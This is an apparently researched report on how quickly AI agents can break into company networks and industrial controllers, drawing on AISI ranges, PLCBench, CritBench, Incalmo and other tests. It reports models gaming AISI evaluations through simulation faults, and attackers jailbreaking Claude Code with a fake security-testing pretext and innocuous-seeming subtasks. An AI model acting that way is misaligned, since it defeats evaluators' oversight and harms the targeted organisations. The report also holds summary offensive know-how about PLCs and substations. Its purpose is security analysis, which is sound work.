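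With three successes in only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's post also doesn't report where the other seven attempts on Cooling Tower stopped. They may have failed in the office part of the network, as the earlier version did, or at the industrial equipment. The benchmarks PLCBench and CritBench test AI agents on such equipment more directly.

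A 30% success rate would be enough for an attacker who could keep trying under the same conditions, because ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Attempts against one real utility would not be independent, since a failed attempt might alert the staff, who could close the route for all later ones. AISI, by contrast, can restore its range to the same state before each run.

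In July 2026 AISI reported on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download and run, which makes their safeguards against misuse easy to remove. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model released less than seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI found a broadly similar pattern on its other ranges. A full attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only about $1.19, so an attacker could afford many attempts, but these would help little if the model always got stuck at the same point.

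The same month, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. For example, a model may reach the goal of a test through a fault in the simulation instead of doing the work the designers meant to measure. Such a success would overstate what the model could do at a real company. But real attackers can also use routes that nobody intended, so the line between cheating and good hacking is not always clear.

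### What AISI says about defended networks

AISI says its ranges are easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders, lack security tools that companies often use, and do not penalize models for actions that would set off an alert. It therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In May, after the completions of Cooling Tower, AISI again wrote that its evidence did not show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems.

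The lack of a penalty for triggering alerts probably affects the agents' speed as well as their success rate. An agent that doesn't have to hide can scan every machine at once and try passwords as fast as the network allows. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed, like Volt Typhoon at Littleton, has to work more slowly or in smaller steps.

Other test conditions make the agents look less capable than they are. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expects that more tokens, which an attacker could choose to use, would have improved the results.

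### Human hours are not running time

AISI's 20-hour figure for The Last Ones measures how difficult the range is for a person. A model that completes the range may have taken one hour or 40. AISI's posts on the two ranges report steps and tokens but no running times, so the Cooling Tower result doesn't show how long a model takes to gain control.

AISI also uses human hours to track progress over time, on a separate set of shorter tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's results to calculate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human time, that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

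In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, a rate that multiplies the horizon by almost six in a year instead of almost three. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

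AISI's set of tasks is now too easy to measure the best models precisely. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, although AISI allowed it only 2.5 million tokens per task. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend or were a one-off jump.

A longer time horizon means that a model can finish harder work before it makes a mistake it can't recover from. The trend does not mean that attacks take half as long every 4.7 months. A model that can manage only 16 minutes of expert work needs a person to direct and correct it throughout a long attack, which then moves at the person's pace. The time horizon is therefore a better guide to whether an autonomous attack is possible than to how fast it would be.

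### Fifteen hours in a hardened office network

AISI has since built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve the range, compared with 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the older one in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

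Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional commercial research company, not a power company as its name suggests. The network has separate parts for office work, administration and research, and is far better protected than The Last Ones. The agents started without any login details and had to gain administrative control of the research part. The designers had planted a chain of weaknesses in The Last Ones for the agent to find, but they deliberately built no way into Zero Energy. The agents found their own by forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools.

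AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median run took almost three times as long.

A configuration error made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended by giving the models access to protected internal systems, so they did not have to break into the outer machines first. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The computers ran automatic security software, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were also off, whereas an attacker using the public version of the model would first have to get around them.

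The range is also small and has no cloud services, real users or legacy systems. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that a fully on-premises network is unusual today. That may matter less for utilities, because many control networks still run on the owner's premises. The lack of legacy systems is a bigger difference, since control networks often contain old devices with little protection of their own. Those devices could make a real control network easier to attack than Zero Energy, but the need to understand unfamiliar industrial equipment could make it harder.

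Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also saw no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

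At a rough estimate, an attempt on either of the two older ranges would last about 21 hours if it used the full 100 million tokens. This assumes the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy figures, which used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 4.7 million an hour. Mythos Preview may work much faster or slower, and a successful attempt can end before the budget runs out, so the estimate shows only that such attempts could plausibly last hours rather than minutes or weeks.

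### Under an hour where the flaws are known

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured much shorter times on less well-protected networks. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) describes a system that reached its goal in 37 of 40 simulated company networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each. In ten of the networks the goal was to copy important data, and in the other 30 it was to take full control of important machines. Reaching one such target counted as a success, so the system did not have to take over the whole network.

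The study first appeared in January 2025, and the researchers have since expanded it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI systems for security testing, describes the Incalmo test set as ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. The study's current version has four times as many networks and uses Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, so the times are slightly more recent than the study's original date suggests.

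Incalmo is fast partly because its language model only selects the next step, such as searching a machine for passwords or moving to another machine. Ordinary programs that the researchers wrote in advance carry out the step. In a network based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the model first tried a web server that gave no route further into the network. It then tried another, found login details there and used them to reach the databases.

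Language models without these prepared programs did much worse. The best of the other systems, which also used Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in only three of the 40 networks. In the networks the researchers examined closely, 47% to 90% of the steps it tried were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. Caldera, an automated attack tool that doesn't use a language model, also made little progress and sometimes attacked the machine it was running on.

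The prepared programs saved time only because a model could choose which one to use in a network it had never seen, which supports the earlier distinction between a script and an autonomous attacker. Incalmo's times probably don't apply to a control centre, because the researchers tested only publicly known flaws and gave the system ready-made ways to exploit them. An attacker would need similar programs for substation equipment, and someone would have to write them first.

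The networks also had no defenders. The gap between Incalmo's 12 to 54 minutes and the 15.4 hours for Zero Energy suggests that well-maintained security can delay an AI attacker by many hours even if nobody is watching, though the two tests used different models and goals.

### Recreating an attack on a water treatment plant

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tested its AI system ALOHA on a simulated water treatment plant. ALOHA uses Claude to recreate known cyberattacks so that defenders can test their protection against them. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that reconstructing a complex attack with more than 100 steps took three hours with ALOHA, compared with the weeks it would typically take.

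A person gives ALOHA a written description of an attack. Claude turns the description into a series of steps and carries them out on a copy of the target with no outside connection. The defenders then improve their protection, and ALOHA attacks again. Without ALOHA, programmers have to go through hundreds of tools to rebuild an attack and correct the errors by hand, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

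PNNL's researchers chose the plan for the attack. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, they also built the software around Claude and wrote some of the tools it used to act on the network. When a prepared tool failed in one run, Claude found another known method that did the same job.

The published accounts differ on what took three hours. PNNL's news release says defending against the attack took that long. Anthropic says reconstructing the attack did, and describes the figure as PNNL's estimate. AFCEA, a military communications and security association, writes that ALOHA completed attack sequences in three hours. All three may describe the same work, since ALOHA runs an attack as it reconstructs it. But a defender would also need time to change the defenses.

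The comparison with weeks is also an estimate. PNNL does not report timing a human team on the same attack. AFCEA's article gives a more specific comparison. One person had needed 20 to 30 days to turn a leaked 30-to-40-page handbook from the ransomware group Conti into working attack steps, and ALOHA did it in about an hour.

These results don't show how long an AI agent would take to gain control of an unfamiliar plant. ALOHA had a description of an attack that somebody had already planned, so Claude did not have to discover which equipment mattered or how to reach it. PNNL and Anthropic don't report whether the attack changed the flow or treatment of water in the simulation. The test does suggest that AI could greatly shorten the preparation for a repeat attack. An attacker with a good account of an earlier intrusion might adapt it to a new target in hours, if the target was similar enough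 and the attacker could test the adapted attack on similar equipment.

PNNL ran the test in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which was already an old model when Anthropic wrote about the test. A newer model would probably need fewer prepared tools, but it might not be much faster, because the model may have spent part of the three hours waiting for the plant's computers to respond.

### Comparing the times with those of people

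| Test | Attacker's starting point | Defenders | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Access to the network | None | Data copied in 6 of 10 attempts by Mythos Preview | Not given in AISI's posts |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Access to the network | None | Industrial attack completed in 3 of 10 attempts by Mythos Preview | Not given in AISI's posts |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Access to internal systems, but no login details | Automatic security software only | Control of the research network in all 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra | Median 15.4 hours, fastest about 5.3 hours |
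| Incalmo, 2025 | A machine outside the internal network | None | At least one important target in 37 of 40 networks | 12 to 54 minutes |
| ALOHA, summer 2025 | Description of a known attack, and prepared tools | Improved their protection between attacks | More than 100 steps recreated | About three hours, by PNNL's estimate |

The closest human comparison for Zero Energy is the CISA test published in 2024, in which the red team took over a domain controller after about two weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra gained a similar level of control over one part of a network in 15.4 hours, about 20 times faster in calendar time. But if the testers worked ordinary office hours, they put in only about 80 hours over those two weeks. By that measure the model was about five times faster, and the rest of the difference comes from its working through nights and weekends.

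Even a factor of five may be too high, because CISA's testers had to avoid notice and lost some of their access, and the models in Zero Energy had neither problem. But the testers got in through an existing backdoor, whereas the models had to work out new methods of attack.

AI attackers may also be able to work on many targets at once. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 100 such runs would cost less than $17,000. A state that wanted to enter dozens of utilities on the same day, as attackers did with wind and solar farms in Poland, would no longer need dozens of skilled teams to get through the office networks.

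How much 15 hours matters depends on how quickly defenders react. At the water utility that CISA tested, staff cut off the first infected computers within two to 20 minutes. Only the fastest Incalmo attacks would have finished in that time, and even GPT-6.2 Astra's best run on Zero Energy would have needed hours more. But in the SANS survey of industrial organisations, the median time to detect an incident was about a day, several hours longer than a typical run.

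## AI agents tested on industrial controllers and substation equipment

An AI agent that can reach a programmable logic controller (PLC) over a network still has to learn how to communicate with it, what it controls and which changes would do harm. In August 2026, researchers reported that agents did all of this in 75 of 240 runs on real PLCs. Runs averaged about half an hour. Other tests that year covered substation equipment, a laboratory version of a factory and attack planning. In most of these tests, the agent started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain, and none involved a working grid.

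### Real controllers, simulated machinery

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested five AI models on PLCs from four manufacturers. The PLCs were real, but a computer simulated the machinery they controlled, sending them sensor readings and calculating how the process would respond to their commands. Agents could therefore overfill a simulated tank many times without causing a real spill.

The four simulated processes, none of which involved electricity, were a water tank, a heater, a tank with both level and temperature control, and a set of four connected tanks. The agent had to push the process into a harmful state, such as an overfull tank, and keep it there for 30 seconds.

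Every agent started with network access to the PLC, the PLC's address, a description of the process and a limited view of the process readings. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which of the PLC's stored values affected the process. The test therefore leaves out the stages that took the attackers in Ukraine months, such as searching an office network and crossing into OT. The agents' starting position most resembles that of someone who has found a PLC exposed to the internet, although such an attacker might have no live process readings.

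Each model made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process. An attempt could last at most 100 actions or one hour.

| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes (of 16) | Median actions to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 39 |
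| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 | 76 |

The overall success rate was 31.3%, but GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79% of its runs and the other four models in 19% of theirs. Attackers can choose their model, so GPT 5.5's result is a better guide to the threat than the overall rate. Even that result may understate what AI can do, since the researchers did not test newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest office network.

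Even GPT 5.5 succeeded in all three attempts with only nine of the 16 combinations, though it succeeded at least once with every one. Such failures would matter to an attacker who needs one particular PLC and may get only one chance, but an attacker with dozens of similar targets could accept some of them.

### Where the runs stopped

In 98 of the 165 failed runs, the agent never got a valid reading from the PLC. In another 62, it changed a value that the process depended on but did not sustain the harmful state. The other five runs ended between those two points.

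Two of the four PLCs accounted for 96 of the 98 early failures. On one, agents found the PLC's data-exchange service in all 60 runs but got a reading from it in only 12. On the other, they found the service in only 12 of 60 runs. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got a reading from either PLC. Zhou and colleagues tested only one device from each manufacturer, so they can't tell whether the communication method or something else about the device caused these failures.

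Agents also made 60 attempts on a software version of a PLC that used one common communication method for all four processes. They changed a value that mattered in all 60, compared with 137 of 240 attempts on the real PLCs. Among the attempts that got that far, the software version was no easier. Agents sustained the harmful state in 50% of them, compared with 55% on the real PLCs.

An attacker who sets up a working connection to one make of PLC in advance would therefore remove the first obstacle but still face the second. The attackers described in the US advisory of August 2026 may be preparing in this way, since they use AI to write scripts on top of an existing software library. Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar communication methods slow an agent but do not provide lasting protection.

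Of the 142 runs in which an agent obtained a reading from a PLC, 141 went on to write a value that the PLC accepted. The researchers had deliberately set up their PLCs to allow this. A PLC that checked who was sending a command might have stopped many of these runs, but many older devices cannot do this.

### Why an accepted command may have no effect

An intruder can change a value in a PLC without causing physical harm. Suppose an intruder tells a PLC to switch on a pump that fills a tank. The PLC repeats its program several times a second, and in the next cycle it may switch the pump off again because the water is already high enough. If the pump keeps running, a safety rule may open a drain before the tank overflows. The intruder may also have changed a value that doesn't control the pump.

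In 137 runs, agents changed a value that the process depended on. In 115 of them, the process went outside its normal range for at least five seconds, and in 75 it stayed in the harmful state for the required 30 seconds. Success depended heavily on the process. Agents succeeded in 25 of the 34 runs that got this far with the single tank, but in only 11 of 33 with the four connected tanks, where they had to overfill one tank while keeping another at a normal-looking level. The flow between the tanks made that difficult.

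GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other models succeeded in 37 of 97. So the main obstacle for the strongest model was establishing communication with the PLC. But the simulated processes were simple, with one controller each. The test included no operators who could step in, and it did not measure equipment damage or effects across a whole plant.

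The rules made the task harder than a real attack in one respect, because they barred agents from stopping the PLC or changing its program. The attackers at the smaller Polish heat and power plant stopped the PLCs, so they did not have to hold the process in any particular state.

On a grid, the attacker's goal affects how much the gap between a command and its effect matters. An opened breaker normally stays open until someone closes it, so an attacker who only wants an outage has little to do after opening it. Damaging a generator or a transformer is probably more like the tasks in PLCBench, because the attacker has to keep the equipment in a harmful state while relays and operators act to protect it.

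### What the agents could see

Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs but gave the agents more information about the process, including intermediate measurements and the state of the control loop. They used three of the processes and the two PLCs that agents had little trouble communicating with. Among runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89).

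The fuller view improved results only among the weaker models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 18 of its runs with each view, while the other four models went from 20 successes in 72 runs to 39. With the limited view, those four could often send commands that mattered but could not tell well enough what the commands were doing, so better information made up for part of the difference in ability.

Process data is therefore useful even to an attacker who cannot control the equipment. CISA's testers accessed such readings at one organisation without entering its OT network. An agent with live readings and access to a PLC could check the result of each change and correct its next attempt. Zhou and colleagues recommend that operators separate access to detailed readings from permission to change anything.

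Attackers may also learn about industrial processes from AI models. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky warns that industrial firms are entering their operational technology (OT) problems into public AI models, and that attackers will eventually use the knowledge that builds up there. This prediction would come true only if AI companies trained their models on those conversations or someone stole the conversations.

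### How long the runs took

The 240 runs occupied the PLCs for 118 hours in total, an average of 29.5 minutes each. That average includes the failed runs, many of which continued until the agent had used all 100 actions, so it does not show how long an agent needs to succeed. Zhou and colleagues measured success in actions rather than minutes because the models' response times depended on the companies running them.

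No run exceeded 100 actions, so the average action took at least 18 seconds. The median successful run reached its goal at the 42nd action, which would take roughly 12 minutes or more at that pace, though a model that responds unusually fast could have needed less. Because of the time limit, no success took much longer than an hour.

The researchers also wrote a script for each combination, with instructions for communicating with the PLC and making the necessary changes already built in. These scripts reached the goal in 50 to 345 seconds, including the 30 seconds that the harmful state had to last. Much of that time was spent waiting for a tank to fill or a temperature to rise, which faster reasoning cannot shorten. Agents took longer mainly because they had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and what to change.

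These times include the last part of the time to control, after the attacker has reached the PLC, and the time to effect, both defined earlier. PLCBench had no human testers, so it doesn't show how the agents' speed compares with a person's. The week of reconnaissance at the smaller Polish plant is not a fair comparison, because those attackers had a whole plant to explore.

### Substation equipment

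*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, April 2026) tested AI agents on the equipment of digital substations, in which protective relays and other devices exchange measurements and commands over a shared data network. Of the 81 tasks, 30 required the agent to interpret files describing a substation's equipment, for example to count its relays, and another 30 required it to analyse recorded network traffic. The remaining 21 involved a live simulated device, on which the agent might have to open a circuit breaker or change a relay's settings.

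OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, with an overall score of 86.4%. Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download, scored 76.6%, and GPT-5 mini and MiniMax M2.5 came close to that. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, scored 43.3%. The larger models were almost perfect at taking inventory from the files, so they could evidently interpret substation terminology.

Agents had more trouble with the live device. They could usually find out what it contained, but they often tried to change read-only values. They also misread numerical codes in its replies. Some agents got stuck repeating themselves when the device returned something unfamiliar or gave no error message.

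Keppler and colleagues removed much of this difficulty by writing programs that handled the details of substation communication, so the agent only had to choose what to read or change. Without these programs, the agent had to work mostly with general computer commands.

| Model | Score on live tasks without special tools | Score on live tasks with special tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
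| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

Prepared programs made a similar difference in Incalmo's attacks on company networks. Someone needs to write such tools only once for each type of equipment, and an AI model could also help write them.

Keppler and colleagues write that agents did badly on the tasks with the most serious consequences, such as disabling a relay's protection. GPT-5.1's score with the special tools is equivalent to failing less than half of one task out of 21, so their statement must mainly apply to weaker models and runs without the tools. The paper gives the overall benefit of the tools as 19.7 percentage points, but its scores for the five models imply about 18.

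The median run took 25 seconds with GPT-5.1 and about a minute with the slowest models. These times don't measure how long an agent would take to gain control of a substation, because each run covered one small task and most tasks involved only reading files or recordings. The researchers had also connected the agent to the right device beforehand and told it what to achieve.

The simulated device was a program on an ordinary computer, and its breaker was a value in that program. The agent succeeded if the value changed. PLCBench would count that as an accepted command and would still check the effect on the process being controlled. For a breaker, an accepted command may be nearly enough to cause a physical effect, unless the equipment has a safeguard that blocks it. For a relay, it could fall far short, because a changed setting does nothing until a fault or an overload occurs. The relay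 tool used in Kyiv in 2016 had the same limit.

### Sixteen minutes in a laboratory factory

In PLCBench and CritBench, AI agents start at the device. In a test by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, they also had to reach it through the network. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the firm built a model of a manufacturing plant in its laboratory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. It told the AI models only where each part of the network began and ended. The models achieved all eight goals the firm set, and in the last test one of them took control of the arm and moved it.

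In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to go from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. That is the shortest published time for this route, but the article doesn't give the number of runs or the other times. The models needed a person's approval before taking any physical action, so the final step was not autonomous.

Firewalls and other security measures slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in another run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The models often got around these obstacles. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done, but a single run combined work that would previously have taken several specialists days to complete. That comparison appears to be an estimate, since the article doesn't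 mention a human team pursuing the same goals.

Staff at the water utility that CISA tested cut off most of the infected computers in less than 16 minutes. Help Net Security writes that 16 minutes leaves people almost no time to intervene, which may still be true of most organisations. Its article mentions no defenders responding to the alerts in Booz Allen's laboratory.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. In September 2026, a few weeks before the article appeared, it announced a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026).

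A single gateway in the laboratory had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified, so a model that controlled the gateway did not have to break into each device separately. A grid control centre is connected to its substations in a similar way, which is why attackers in Ukraine could open breakers at dozens of substations from a few workstations.

### Attack plans that worked in a simulator

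In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos published a study of how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three of the ten models Frenos tested produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

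Frenos told the models about the target, the access they already had, the actions available to them and the goal. The models had to put the actions in an order that would reach the goal, and the researchers checked the plans in a simulator. *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an article on the Italian technology news site Key4biz, reports that the three best models scored 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%, while the other three that Frenos classed as frontier models scored 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. Among models that anyone can download, the best non-American one scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

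Frenos did not name any of the models, so other researchers can't repeat the test or judge how quickly the weaker ones are likely to catch up. It is also unclear why models that Frenos puts in the same class scored so differently. Some low scores may partly reflect safeguards that made models refuse to plan attacks, rather than a lack of ability. Frenos gains customers when operators worry about AI, which gives it a reason to emphasise the highest scores. But it acknowledged that the study did not show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

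The scores could also be too low because of the test set-up, which Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, described to Sabin as relatively simple. He said that software giving the models more context and feedback could have improved their results. The study did not test this, but it is plausible because models did better with special tools in CritBench and with fuller readings in PLCBench.

According to Yeni Şafak, the models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed they had access that they did not have, mistakes that would be serious in a real attack. In the invented attack on a distribution utility, a model could probably have written a sensible plan within minutes to log in to the maintenance account, learn how the substations respond, and then open the breakers. But the intruder spent weeks collecting passwords before obtaining that account, and a plan that starts with the account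 already in hand would not have shortened that work.

An agent that carries out its own plan can recover from such a mistake by noticing it and trying something else, but this takes time and leaves traces. The successful agents in PLCBench typically needed about 40 actions to cause harm through a single PLC, even though they already had network access and a clear goal.

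## Real attacks that ran with little human direction

Attackers have long used software that runs unattended, first worms and more recently AI agents. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. In January 2026, an AI model found a Mexican water utility's industrial interface within hours of an attacker's break-in but could not log in. Neither attack gave anyone control of industrial equipment.

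### Slammer's ten minutes

The Slammer worm began copying itself between computers shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, worked out its growth from traffic on several monitored networks. The number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the computers with the flaw it exploited. The researchers recorded almost 75,000 infected addresses in half an hour and thought the true number was higher.

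At the initial rate, the worm would have spread from one computer to 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. It took longer because more and more copies reached machines that were already infected, and because its own traffic clogged the networks it travelled over.

Slammer spread fast because each infected computer sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses without waiting to find out whether a computer was there. A copy could infect only machines running a particular Microsoft database program without the latest fix. Code Red, a worm from 2001, waited for a response from each address, and its numbers doubled only about every 37 minutes. It still infected more than 359,000 machines, probably more than Slammer did.

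This method also worked despite mistakes. The part of Slammer that picked addresses had two errors, so each copy could reach only some of the internet, but thousands of copies starting from different points covered the rest. In Kyiv in 2016, by contrast, the attackers' relay tool had to reach particular devices, so one addressing mistake made it useless.

People made all the decisions behind Slammer before its release, when they chose the flaw and wrote the code. Defenders could have prepared too, since Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. On the day of the release, many networks began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but it had long since infected almost every computer it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. In a later article, Paxson, Savage and colleagues described the human response to Slammer as ineffective.

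Any one model of industrial device is much rarer than a popular database program, which slows a worm that picks addresses at random but doesn't stop it. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour. By the same arithmetic, infections in a population of 1,000 would double about every ten minutes, and the worm would take two to three hours to spread. This assumes that every device accepts traffic from the internet and can send data as fast as the servers of 2003 did, which is not true of many industrial devices.

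### Lost displays at a nuclear plant

Later on the day of its release, Slammer disrupted monitoring at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. According to NRC (2003), a notice from the US nuclear regulator, the worm's traffic overloaded the plant's network until its computers could no longer communicate. By 16:50 the operators had lost a display of the plant's safety readings, which was down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 17:13 they had also lost the plant's process computer, which was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

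The operators could have used these systems to follow pressure and temperature during an accident, according to CBS News. The owner had shut the reactor down in February 2002 after workers found a hole in the cap of its pressure vessel. An analogue backup of the safety display kept working, according to a news report reposted by the mailing list Information Security News. The operators lost some of their ability to monitor the plant, but nobody else gained control of it. The regulator did not consider the event significant because the plant's control and protection functions were unaffected.

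The worm entered through a connection that the plant's owner had overlooked. The owner's firewall blocked the type of traffic Slammer used, but a consultant's separate data line joined the office network behind the firewall. The worm infected a server at the consultant's company, crossed that line and reached the plant's network, which had no firewall of its own. The regulator had warned nuclear operators about such connections almost a year earlier. The owner's IT staff had dealt with the warning without telling the plant's computer engineers, who also did not know that a fix for the database program existed.

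The worm was released at around half past midnight Ohio time, and the safety display failed about 16 hours later. The regulator's notice doesn't give the time when Slammer entered the plant's network, but it records slow computers from the morning onward, so staff had hours to notice a problem. Shutting down the infected server was enough to remove the worm, because it existed only in the server's memory.

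GAO's congressional testimony later that year, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2003), listed the incident at the plant among cyberattacks on control systems. "Attack" is a loose term here, since Slammer picked its addresses at random and carried no code meant to cause damage. All the disruption came from the worm's traffic.

The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, also ran part of the Ohio grid. Its chief executive told Congress that the company's grid computers were immune to Slammer because they did not use Microsoft software, according to Electricity Forum's *'Slammer' Virus Didn't Cause Outage*. He was defending the company after the August 2003 blackout, but his claim is plausible because a worm with one fixed method can't infect a computer that lacks the flaw it exploits. The worm's traffic can still clog the network that the computer depends on, as happened at Davis-Besse.

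### NotPetya's 45 seconds

NotPetya, which struck Ukraine in 2017, spread even faster inside single organisations. It brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds and infected part of a major transport hub in 16 seconds, according to HYPR, a company that sells login security. Both figures originally come from Andy Greenberg's 2018 investigation for WIRED, *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History*. In the fastest criminal breakout of 2025, attackers took 27 seconds to reach just one more machine.

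NotPetya spread in two ways, neither of which required anyone to click on anything. One used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier. The other took passwords from an infected computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines, so computers with the latest fixes were also at risk. If one administrator's password worked on many computers, an organisation could lose all of them within moments.

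The 45 seconds don't include the work people did beforehand. According to Smarter MSP, a trade blog, a Russian intelligence team broke into the servers of M.E.Doc, a widely used Ukrainian accounting program, and spread NotPetya through an update that businesses then installed. The attackers chose the supplier, the methods of spreading and the moment of release, and after that the malware ran without them.

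In an interview with Greenberg, the host of the podcast Darknet Diaries describes NotPetya as a worm meant to spread to as many computers as possible and permanently disable them. If it had reached a Windows server running SCADA software, it would probably have wrecked the server. The operators would have been unable to monitor the grid or control it in the usual way, but the attackers would not have been able to open a breaker.

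Slammer and NotPetya didn't take control of equipment because they contained no information about it. They ran the same way on a computer in a power station as on one in a bank, so they didn't need to gather information about each computer first. A worm could carry breaker commands and target lists, as the Industroyer malware did, but only for sites that somebody had already studied.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

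An AI agent can do some of that studying itself. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed attackers using Claude Code, a version of its Claude model that can run commands on a computer, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

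Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by how useful it might be to a spy. It worked on several targets at once and kept notes, so it could resume an intrusion days later without a person reconstructing what had happened. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences, and by giving it tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

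People chose the targets and had to approve the move from searching a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to reach further machines, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per intrusion campaign. Because of these approvals, the campaign falls somewhat short of an autonomous attack.

At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected the figure the next day. No person could have typed commands that fast, but the request rate is a poor guide to how long an intrusion took. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to scan a target, find a weakness, break in and start exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving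 the break-in. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, with five to 20 minutes of human review.

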